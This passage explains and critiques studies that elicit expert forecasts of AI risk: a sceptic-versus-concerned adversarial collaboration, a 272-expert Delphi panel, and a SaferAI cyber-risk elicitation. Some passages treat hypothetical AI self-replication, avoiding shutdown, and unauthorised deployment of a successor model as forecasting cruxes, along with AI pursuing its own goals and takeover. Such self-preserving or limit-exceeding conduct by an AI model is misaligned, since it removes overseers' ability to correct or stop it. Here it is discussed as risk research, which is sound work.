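This is zero when *p* is 0% or 100%, and highest at 50%. Riley's uncertainty is now 0.611. It would fall to 0.423 after a "yes" and rise to 0.639 after a "no", so the expected uncertainty is 0.20 × 0.423 + 0.80 × 0.639, or 0.596. Resolving the crux would therefore be expected to remove 0.015, or about 2.4% of Riley's current uncertainty. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove 100%.

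A question about an event that would greatly change people's estimates can still score badly on this measure if they think the event very unlikely. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. But the sceptics gave these events a probability of about 0.25%, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the answer. Consistency also limits how much a sceptic can expect to move. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to later having an estimate of 1% or above, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

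### The best crux, worked through

To find out which answers would bring the groups closer, the researchers paired each sceptic with each concerned participant, making 121 pairs. The best question overall was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. For 49 of the pairs, this question was expected to produce the most agreement, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together.

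The report illustrates the calculation with a sceptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael.

| METR's conclusion | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Models have these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| No such finding by the deadline | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A "yes" would widen the gap between Blake and Yael to 30.3 points, and a "no" would narrow it to 19.2. Blake gave "yes" a 15% probability and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22.2% using the geometric mean of odds. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before.

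Rosenberg and colleagues report a slightly larger reduction, of 5.35% or 1.2 points, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying the difference between the two probabilities by the difference between their log odds gives a disagreement of 1.135, which is expected to fall to 1.074. That reduction matches their percentage to within rounding. Taking 5.35% off the original 22.7 points gives their figure of 21.48. On either measure, about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

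The reduction also depends on one of the two being surprised by the answer. On Yael's figures, Yael's expected estimate after the answer is 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4, or 22.9%, the same as before. Someone with consistent beliefs can't expect the answer to move their estimate in a particular direction. The gap narrows only because the calculation gives some weight to Blake's view that a "yes" is less likely than Yael thinks.

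Most of the convergence on this crux would come from concerned participants becoming less worried if years passed without the dangerous abilities appearing. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1%, but the median sceptic thought a "yes" only 1% likely.

### What each side wanted to know

The table gives each group's median answers for some of the cruxes. Before the groups considered any crux, the median was 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the sceptics.

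| Event by 2030 | Probability: concerned | Probability: sceptics | Catastrophe estimate if it happens: concerned | Catastrophe estimate if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or similar finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
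| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Careful experts agree on an in-principle solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |

Each group's most valuable crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic wouldn't react if alignment researchers became less worried. Finding out whether those researchers had become less worried would therefore probably widen the gap, since only the concerned group would respond. Rosenberg and colleagues think these cruxes mainly reflect informational influence, because participants assume that people they trust would change their minds only if new evidence had appeared. They accept that normative influence could also play a part, and the study can't separate the two.

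Some popular topics mattered little to participants' estimates. The median participant in each group would not have changed their estimate after learning that the American economy had grown by 4% a year until 2030, or that the government required tests of AI systems before deployment. Very rapid growth mattered more, but participants disagreed about what it would mean. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten of the 22 would raise their estimate of catastrophe, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Some thought such growth would mean that AI was dangerously capable, while others thought it would be a sign that people had learned to control it.

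These rankings are rough. When participants had ten minutes to consider the question about AI killing people in two events, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if this happened was 37%. In the one-hour version it was 17%, below the group's starting estimate, so the same event lowered the estimate instead of raising it. Participants also seem to be poor at predicting their own reactions. Concerned forecasters often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of growing attention from policymakers.

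The study also did not measure what participants would believe if several cruxes, say five, all came out "yes". Five such answers might close more of the gap between the two groups than one would, but not five times as much if the same underlying progress in AI produced them all.

### Agreement over a thousand years

Both groups expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

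| When at least one of these outcomes first happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The rows are separate medians, so they needn't add up.)

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) presents the sceptics' long-run risk estimate as its main idea. That estimate corrects the impression that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% thinks AI is harmless, and several sceptics described even a 1% risk as high. But for planning, the timing of the risk matters as much as the total. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450, so a government that trusted the sceptics would expect to have centuries to prepare.

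The agreement on totals is also weaker than it looks, because two people can both say 30% while one is thinking of extinction and the other of widespread misery caused by human misuse of AI. The groups still disagreed widely about extinction itself. The median probability given to AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 was 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% in the sceptical group.

### Why they still disagreed

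Ignorance of the other side's arguments is unlikely to explain the disagreement. At the end of the debate, participants listed the best arguments for each position, and each side's list of its opponents' arguments closely resembled the opponents' own list. Rosenberg and colleagues call this evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" fits better, because the researchers judged the resemblance themselves and some participants still complained of being misunderstood.

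A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study also noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned side's list left out the first argument on the original, which was that many things must go right for humanity to survive. This may be the most important argument, because the two sides seem to multiply the probabilities of different things.

Suppose a sceptic thinks extinction requires five steps, each with a 25% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of extinction is then 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. Suppose a concerned participant thinks survival requires three things to go right, each with a 91% chance. The probability of survival is then 0.91³, or about 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of catastrophe. The inputs are invented, but the results are close to the groups' actual medians. Both calculations are correct, and the two participants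 differ in what they expect to happen by default once AI is much more capable than people.

The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They doubted that AI would have a reason to kill everyone and thought doing so would be hard. The concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They thought an AI with almost any ambitious goal might want the resources people depend on. Robert Aumann's theorem about rational disagreement, mentioned in the previous section, assumes that people have identical starting beliefs, which *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls problematic in practice.

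Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the difference to worldviews that extend beyond AI. They found the concerned group more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of the summary disputed this. One pointed out that the study only shows how these people reason about AI, not how they reason in general. Another argued that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, whatever their temperament. A third replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the argument for AI risk is much weaker for having failed to persuade people with good forecasting records. This last reply has some merit, but superforecasters earned their records on events only a year or two away.

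The 22 participants may also have disagreed partly because they turned ignorance into numbers differently, though nobody tested this. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die with a star on one face and possibly on three others. Someone asked how confident to be of rolling a star might reasonably say 1 in 6, counting only the known star. Someone asked whether a star could come up might say 4 in 6. If sceptics count only demonstrated dangers while concerned participants also count those they can't rule out, their estimates will differ even if they know the same facts.

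In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement without bringing anyone together. They used language models to break down arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast into premises and compared the premises of optimistic and pessimistic guests. On existential risk, the guests differed mainly over forecasts and what causes what. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

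This supports the view that the dispute is mostly about predictions, not values. Koçak and colleagues argue that their method shows bystanders much of what an adversarial collaboration takes months to establish about a disagreement. It certainly takes less work, but the models had to fill in unstated premises behind 76% of the conclusions, and a podcast guest can't correct them. The method also doesn't show how much a change in any premise would change a guest's probability, which is what the cruxes were designed to measure.

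### What the debate was good for

The institute could have collected nearly the same probabilities in an afternoon. The two months of work also produced a record of which arguments each side found strong, and a list of dated events with each person's reaction written down in advance. For a regulator, that record is more useful than the two medians. It suggests, for instance, that independent tests for self-copying and resistance to shutdown would inform both camps, while another debate about near-term economic growth probably wouldn't. An organiser might get more from the method by using it after a Delphi panel has shown which disagreements are worth the time.

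Most of the cruxes have deadlines in 2030, so they can't resolve as "no" yet. They could resolve as "yes" earlier, but it isn't clear that any of the events has met the study's conditions, some of which are demanding. One crux is whether an AI will, without being asked, write software that is better than itself at writing AI software, and deploy it without permission. The growing share of AI-led research at Anthropic, described earlier, doesn't settle this, because people there still supervise the work. If METR's tests find nothing by the deadline, the participants' figures imply that the concerned group's median estimate will be about 23% and the sceptical group's will still be 0.1%.

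## A Delphi panel of 272 experts on 24 AI risks

In the 2023 debate, 22 people had eight weeks for a single question. From September to November 2025, researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT's FutureTech group used an online Delphi panel to ask 272 people who work on AI risk about 24 kinds of harm, ranging from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. The experts looked five years ahead, to September 2030.

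The researchers published the results in June 2026. The experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within the five years if nobody takes extra precautions. News reports repeated this finding, which appears in the researchers' press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (GlobeNewswire, 2026).

### How people joined the panel

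To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk. The researchers emailed people on a list they had compiled, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached others through professional networks, and posted a public self-nomination form. They could track replies only from the emailed list and the nominated colleagues, a total of 826 people, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. Up to 109 of the 272 panellists (40%) therefore came through the form or the networks, and a response rate for them can't be calculated.

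The 20% response rate was higher than AI Impacts achieved, but AI Impacts wrote to a defined population and left risk out of its invitation. People who volunteer in response to a call for experts on AI risk and then complete three long questionnaires probably think the risks are serious, as the researchers acknowledge. The panel also included only nine people from the companies that build the most advanced systems, and 79% of its members lived in Europe or North America.

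Panellists selected themselves a second time by estimating severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise, about eight each on average. The number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain. Asking specialists about their own field makes sense, but it probably raised most of the estimates, because people seldom spend years on a danger they consider trivial. It also means that a ranking of the 24 risks compares the answers of 24 different, overlapping groups.

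Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the bank reviewed the design but had no influence on the analysis. Two of the 272 panelists were bank employees, and the panel named finance as one of the three most vulnerable sectors, but two people can't have made much difference.

### Spreading 100 points over five levels

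For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The researchers described every level in ten areas, three of which appear here.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Direct financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
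| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

A harm counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level in any one area. A financial crash that cost $100 billion but killed nobody would qualify, as would a "total surveillance state". After a trial with six experts, the researchers raised the threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion but left the level below unchanged, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level on the scale.

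Experts filled in the five levels twice, once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make reasonable, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

The points give two different measures. One is the probability of catastrophe, which is simply the share on level 5. The other is mean severity, which multiplies each level by its share and adds up the results. Suppose one expert gives the levels 5%, 10%, 35%, 35% and 15%. Then

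mean severity = 0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.45

Another expert who puts 55% on level 3 and 45% on level 4 also has a mean severity of 3.45, but assigns no probability to catastrophe. The researchers' use of mean severity affected which five risks they listed as most severe.

### What the panel estimated

| Risk | Experts | Catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Catastrophe, with mitigations |
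|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | about 17% | | 7% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | about 17% | | 9% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, hacking or weapons design that could let an AI system, or someone using it, cause mass harm. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries racing one another and releasing unsafe systems as a result. Each percentage is an average over the experts who rated that risk.

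The researchers' five most severe risks include false information but not AI pursuing its own goals, which the panel thought more likely to end in catastrophe. Experts must have put more weight on the middle severity levels for false information. For a reader who cares mainly about the worst outcomes, the catastrophe column is a better guide than the top five.

With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. None of the 24 fell to 5% or below. Environmental harm, at 12%, is the least certain of the five because only 34 people claimed expertise in it. If one of them had changed their estimate from 0% to 100%, the average would have risen by about three percentage points.

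The effect of mitigations is hard to interpret because the researchers described them in only one sentence and left experts to imagine the details. They worried that a more detailed scenario would anchor experts to particular numbers. In the written comments, one expert who rated dangerous capabilities counted compulsory safety tests before release and limits on computing power as pragmatic. Another, who rated power centralisation, had "small scale pragmatic tinkering" in mind. So a government can't use the panel's figures to work out which policies would reduce the risk of dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12%. Each expert also answered for both scenarios, which may have widened the gap between the estimates, since few people would say that reasonable precautions do nothing.

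In a separate question, all the experts could choose up to three of the 24 risks as their main concerns for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation, by 23.5%. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5%. This question avoids the problem of different groups rating different risks, and its ranking differs somewhat from the ranking by severity. For example, overreliance on AI came eighth among the concerns but twentieth by severity.

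### Why the average expert isn't a typical one

Suppose ten experts put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 2%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 30%, 55% and 78%. The mean is 21.5%, the same as the panel's, but the median is 10% and seven of the ten gave less than the mean. Because a probability can't go below zero, experts with low estimates can lower the mean only a little, while one who is nearly certain of catastrophe can raise it a lot.

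These ten answers are invented, but the published interval shows that the real ones were lopsided too. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, and the standard error is the standard deviation (a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean) divided by the square root of the number of experts. For dangerous capabilities, that gives

standard deviation ≈ (26.4 − 16.9) ÷ 3.92 × √120 ≈ 26.5 percentage points

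If the answers had been spread symmetrically around the mean of 21.5%, they would all have been between 0% and 43%, and their standard deviation could have been at most 21.5 points. The actual standard deviation was larger, so some experts must have given answers well over 43%, and more experts must have answered below the mean than above it. The same calculation gives standard deviations of about 29 points for both weapons and power centralisation, and about 20 for false information, each larger than the corresponding mean. This would still be true if a fifth of the experts who claimed expertise in these risks had dropped out before giving their final answers.

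The researchers published the means and the average distributions but not the median probability of catastrophe, which would have been just as easy to publish. They say that experts "diverge sharply" on this probability, and that the median score for overall harm is close to "substantial", the middle level. For several of the 18 risks, the median probability of catastrophe may well be under 10%. The mean would still be correct, but readers need both numbers to see whether most of the panel was alarmed or only part of it.

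The interval of 16.9% to 26.4% shows how much the mean might have varied with a different draw of similar experts. The true risk could lie outside it if the experts share a mistake.

Journalists had trouble reporting these averages. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) said in its headline that one in five scientists thought AI could develop dangerous capabilities, which treats a mean probability as a share of experts. In the example above, every expert thinks a catastrophe is possible, and three out of ten think it more likely than the mean. A mean of about 20% could also come from a panel in which everybody says 20%. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) kept the probability but described the harm as one that "could kill millions", which leaves out the financial and political harms that also qualify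 for the top of the scale.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The comments suggest that some experts gave very high answers because of how they read the scale. In remarks on fraud, false information and cyberattacks, one or more panellists treated $20 billion a year as the threshold for catastrophe, presumably because that adds up to $100 billion over five years, and wrote that the world had already passed it. An expert who reasons this way should put the probability of catastrophe close to 100%, while another who agrees about the facts but pictures a single disaster on the scale of a war might put it at 1%.

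They would also disagree about which losses count. A loss of $100 billion is a catastrophe on the scale, and one panellist pointed out that a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 would lose that much if they were out of work for a year, even if society as a whole had become richer.

Vasco Grilo raised a related problem in a comment under Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a forum post by one of the lead researchers. He wondered how much the probabilities would change if the experts had considered all sources of each risk instead of AI alone. If they would hardly change, AI may not have made the world more dangerous, and people may associate it with harms that would have happened anyway only because it has become part of everything. Nobody had replied by 24 July.

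A panellist commenting on systems that work less well for some groups had asked nearly the same thing. Some versions of a formula doctors use to estimate kidney function overestimate it in certain patients, who then miss out on transplants. Should an expert count all the resulting deaths, or only those beyond what would happen under the most likely alternative? The researchers' instructions don't settle this. The two counts are nearly the same for a new danger, such as an engineered pandemic that nobody could have produced without AI. But they could be very different for fraud, unemployment or disinformation, so Grilo's objection is strongest for the risks that existed long before AI.

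The layout of the questions may also have raised the low estimates. An expert who has no idea and spreads the points evenly over the five levels gives catastrophe 20%. An expert who finds catastrophe far-fetched may still give it five points to be safe. This could explain why even the least alarming of the 24 risks were above 5%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment on the public, a change of format and examples made estimates of extinction risk much lower. Nobody has tried anything similar on this panel.

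### Why the 24 figures can't be added

The probabilities of the 18 risks at 10% or more can't be added to get an overall chance of catastrophe, because they would total at least 180%. If the risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. They are far from independent, though, because one event could count under several of them. For example, an AI-assisted attack that shut down the power supply of several countries could count under weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities and AI security vulnerabilities. It could also count under competitive dynamics if a company had released the system too early, and under governance failure if a regulator had allowed the release.

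Some of the risk categories are causes of others. Peter Slattery told MIT Sloan that competition is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe because it leads to races and unsafe releases. Another gave lack of transparency a low figure because they thought it does little harm in itself and its consequences belong under other headings. The experts therefore didn't share a rule for how to split a disaster with several causes between categories.

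The researchers didn't ask for an overall probability, and they warn against combining the figures. Adding the probabilities does still give the expected number of risk categories that will cause a catastrophe, even if the risks overlap. With 18 risks above 10% and six above 5%, the panel's figures imply that at least 2.1 of the 24 categories, on average, will have caused a catastrophe by September 2030. That might mean a good chance of two or three separate disasters, or a small chance of one so large that it falls under a dozen categories.

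Michael Noetel, another of the lead researchers, summed up the experts' view as at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI (University of Queensland, 2026). This reads like an overall probability, which the experts were never asked for. It is probably too low as a summary of their answers, since the chance of a catastrophe from any cause can't be smaller than the chance from dangerous capabilities alone, which they put at 21.5%. But the AI Impacts surveys showed that experts' answers to broad and narrow questions are often inconsistent, so the panel might have given a lower figure if asked directly.

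Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, accepts that the figures can't be combined but finds it "incredibly worrisome" that so many areas exceed 10%. Overlap between the areas weakens this argument too. If the researchers had split weapons and cyberattacks into two categories, the number of areas above 10% might have risen to 19 with no change in the experts' beliefs.

### What experts saw between rounds

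After the first round, the researchers gave the experts histograms of everyone's answers, along with the panel's anonymous comments and summaries of those comments. The experts could then revise their answers, and the researchers repeated the process in November. A histogram gives more information than the median and quartiles that Dalkey showed his students, because it shows whether a high answer is an outlier or part of a second cluster.

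At least some of the summaries came from an AI model. The example in the supplement, on AI pursuing its own goals, condenses 12 comments into a paragraph. It begins with the worried experts and turns near the end, after a "however", to those who doubt that AI has goals. Participants evidently read these summaries, because one of them singled out that doubt and argued against it at length. Using a language model this way gives it some of the influence of a moderator, although the original comments were available below the summary for participants who wanted to read them.

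It isn't clear whether experts saw feedback on severity once or twice. The researchers describe the same procedure for the second and third rounds, but their example of severity feedback comes only from the third, while their example for vulnerability covers both. Experts may therefore have revised their estimates of catastrophe only once.

### Whether the method limited conformity

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says the Delphi method can reveal real disagreement and limit "pressure to conform". TechTarget describes it as a way to reduce bias and move experts toward a more considered consensus. Comparing the experts' first answers with their last would be a first step in checking either description.

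Neither the paper nor its 14 supplementary files give how much the panel's estimates changed between the first and third rounds, or how many people revised an answer. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether the panel converged. The mean of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities might have started at 15% or at 30%. Readers also can't tell whether the experts who moved were those with extreme views, as in Dalkey's experiments, or whether they moved towards or away from the peak of the histogram.

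The final answers were still far apart, with a standard deviation of 26.5 points, but that alone doesn't show whether the experts conformed. The answers would have converged a great deal if the standard deviation had been 40 in September, and not at all if it had been about the same as the final one.

Some written comments show how individuals reacted. One expert changed their rating of schools and universities from minimally to highly vulnerable to interacting AI systems after reading the other comments, citing reasons such as the sensitivity of student records. Another raised their scores for competitive dynamics on reflection. Others kept their minority views. One wrote that every kind of organisation was highly vulnerable to false information even if that wasn't the consensus, and another kept calling regulators "minimally responsible" for fraud while the panel rated them highly responsible.

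In these cases, the experts who changed their answers seem to have responded to informational influence, while those who didn't seem to have judged independently. The comments can't show how common either response was, because the researchers selected three to five per risk for being representative, distinct, concrete and clear. An expert who moved towards the majority merely to avoid standing out would also have been unlikely to say so in a comment. Crutchfield's experiment showed that such conformity can occur even when answers are anonymous.

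In later rounds, the researchers pre-filled the questionnaire with each participant's earlier answers to save time. This worked against conformity, but perhaps for a bad reason, since experts tired by the many ratings could simply leave their answers as they were. An unchanged answer might therefore reflect either conviction or fatigue.

The researchers must have the answers from each round, since they used them to produce the feedback. They could publish the mean, median and spread for each risk in the first and last rounds, counting only the 214 experts (79%) who completed all three. Otherwise, a shift caused by the other 58 dropping out could look like experts changing their minds. Like the 2022 tournament, the study had no comparison group, so even these figures wouldn't isolate the effect of feedback.

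### Where the panel reached consensus

The researchers did not claim a consensus on catastrophe, though news reports often speak of one. They thought a consensus rule was unsuitable for the catastrophe judgements, in which experts spread points over five levels. They applied their rule only to two sets of ratings on five-point scales, which covered how vulnerable various groups and industries are to each risk and how responsible various groups are for dealing with it.

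The paper gives more than one version of its rule for consensus, and readers can't tell which one produced the published list. In the main text, at least 90% of the answers had to be within one point of the median and more than 60% had to be exactly on it. The supplement lowers the second figure to 50%, and the chart captions give only the 90% condition. Suppose 100 experts rate a group's vulnerability, and 55 choose 4, 20 choose 3, 20 choose 5 and five choose 2. Their answers would count as a consensus according to the supplement and the captions, but not according to the main text.

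The experts agreed most at the top of the scale. Where the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings met the consensus rule, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". The difference is partly arithmetic. If the median is the highest possible score, at least half the experts must have chosen it, which meets or nearly meets the rule's requirement for answers on the median. A score in the middle of the scale can be the median even if fewer than half the experts chose it.

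The best-known result from these ratings is that users and the general public are the most vulnerable to AI risks, while the developers of general-purpose AI and governments are the most responsible for reducing them. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, a panellist, told TechTarget that this consensus was one of the biggest takeaways. The result is unsurprising. As the researchers point out, passengers suffer most from air crashes, and manufacturers and regulators have the main duty to prevent them.

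The panellists' comments show disagreements that don't appear in their ratings. The researchers defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and panellists weighed these differently. The expert who called regulators minimally responsible compared them to judges, who have to deal with crimes but don't commit them. Another thought that users suffer from attacks on AI systems but aren't exposed to them, because the attacks hit the companies that run the systems. If experts give the same score for different reasons, or different scores for the same reasons, counting matching answers is a poor way to measure how far they agree.

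### How much weight the estimates can bear

The researchers argue that many risk-management frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years intolerable and require action. Engineers who apply such limits to dams or reactors usually have failure records and component tests to rely on. The AI panel's 10% is an average of opinions about a loosely defined set of outcomes, so the same limit may not suit both. But a regulator doesn't need great precision. If the true chance of a million deaths from an AI-assisted weapon were 2%, a tenth of the panel's figure for the wider category, most governments would still find it alarming.

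The researchers list several weaknesses in their study. Their experts had no record of accurate forecasting, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than superforecasters do. The levels of harm may not match across areas. For example, a permanent authoritarian regime might belong at the same level as 100 million deaths, not one million. Some categories combine very different threats, such as a state's autonomous weapons and a lone criminal using a chatbot. The panel also rated how bad each risk was, not how easily anyone could reduce it, so its ranking doesn't show where money would do the most good.

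They defend the estimates by noting that figures from forecasting platforms are within a factor of ten of them. This test is lenient, because any forecast above about 2% would pass it for the most likely catastrophes. The tournament's much lower figures for 2030 don't contradict the panel's, because they are for the deaths of 800 million people.

Few outsiders have criticised the paper so far. One reason may be that a large share of the people best qualified to do so are among its 188 authors, many of whom served on the panel.

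Some of these estimates can be checked soon, unlike a forecast of extinction by 2100. In September 2030 it should be possible to say whether AI-assisted weapons have killed a million people, and perhaps whether AI-assisted cyberattacks have cost $100 billion. Checking the cyberattack estimate would first require deciding whether to add up five years of losses or look for a single event, and how to tell which losses AI caused. Other outcomes on the scale, such as a global breakdown of truth and trust, will be as hard to judge then as they are now. The researchers suggest following the same experts over time and using adversarial collaboration on the disagreements that the Delphi rounds left unresolved. The first candidate would be the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, with a definition of catastrophe agreed in advance.

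## Small panels that estimate AI-enabled cyber risk, with human and simulated experts

In 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that develops methods for managing AI risk, divided one crime, ransomware attacks on small companies, into ten quantities and asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate each one. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) These questions were much narrower than those in the Delphi panel, where each of the 272 experts had to decide alone what a broad category such as "dangerous capabilities" might lead to. SaferAI's experts used the IDEA protocol, in which panellists talk to one another between rounds instead of only reading anonymous feedback.

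### Four steps and four numbers

Hanea, Burgman and colleagues set out the IDEA protocol in 2017, and Hemming and colleagues published a practical guide to it a year later. The protocol is named after its four steps. Experts first *investigate* the question and privately write down an estimate. They then *discuss* everyone's estimates and the reasons for them. Next they privately *estimate* again, without having to agree on a joint figure. Finally, the organiser *aggregates* the second estimates, usually by averaging them.

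For each quantity, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are, as a percentage, that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Starting with the extremes makes the expert think about why the answer might be low or high before settling on a number. Experts choose their own confidence level because people who are told to give, say, a 90% range tend to make it too narrow.

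The drawback is that one expert's range may have 60% confidence and another's 95%, so the organiser has to put them on the same footing. If *L* is the lowest value, *H* the highest, *B* the best guess, *C* the expert's confidence and *S* the level the organiser wants, then

new lowest value = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S* ÷ *C*

new highest value = *B* + (*H* − *B*) × *S* ÷ *C*

Suppose an expert estimates that the chance of a ransomware victim paying is between 5% and 40%, with a best guess of 20%, and is 60% confident that the true value lies in that range. To turn this into an 80% range, the organiser multiplies both distances from the best guess by 80 ÷ 60, or 1.33. The lower distance grows from 15 percentage points to 20 and the upper one from 20 to 26.7, so the new range is 0% to 46.7%.

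This correction is rough because it assumes that confidence grows in proportion to the width of the range, which few real distributions would satisfy. If the expert's lowest value had been 2%, the formula would have given −4%, and the organiser would have had to replace it with zero.

Burgman and colleagues' six workshops, described earlier, followed the same steps. Together with Gürçay and colleagues' experiment, they suggest that the discussion usually makes individuals' second estimates more accurate, at least on factual questions. It's less certain that the discussion improves the group's average.

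### Weighting experts by their record

Averaging treats all experts as equally good. Burgman's workshops showed that seniority is a poor way to choose between them, but an organiser can test them. The mathematician Roger Cooke described a method for this in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Before the real questions, the experts answer questions from their own field to which the organiser knows the answers. For each question, they give three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

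These three values divide the possible answers into four bands. The table shows where the true answers to 20 such questions might fall for two invented experts.

| Band | Expected if well calibrated | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Above the 95% value | 1 | 1 | 5 |

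Half of the true answers fall outside B's ranges, when only a tenth should. Cooke measures such a mismatch with

2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s* ÷ *p*)

where *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of true answers in each band and *p* is the expected share. This gives about 0.2 for A and 20.4 for B. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which is roughly 0.97 for A and 0.00014 for B.

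An expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke then multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. But even if B's information score were three times A's, A would get over 2,000 times as much weight as B. On a small panel, the method can let one or two people decide the result. That is reasonable if the test questions resemble the real ones. For ransomware, an organiser could use unpublished figures from an insurer, such as the share of last year's victims who paid, but a good score on those wouldn't show who understands how future AI will help criminals.

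SaferAI gave its experts some simple calibration exercises as practice and weighted them all equally.

### Tying an estimate to a test score

A forecast of the harm from one AI model goes out of date when the next model appears. SaferAI therefore asked experts to estimate the risk if an AI model could solve a certain task. Once experts have done this for several tasks of increasing difficulty, anyone can use a new model's scores on those tasks to find the corresponding risk estimate.

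In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this on a single step, developing malicious software. They used five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles like those in security competitions. For each task, experts assumed it was the hardest one the attackers' AI model could solve, then estimated the attackers' chance of success. The figure without AI was 25%.

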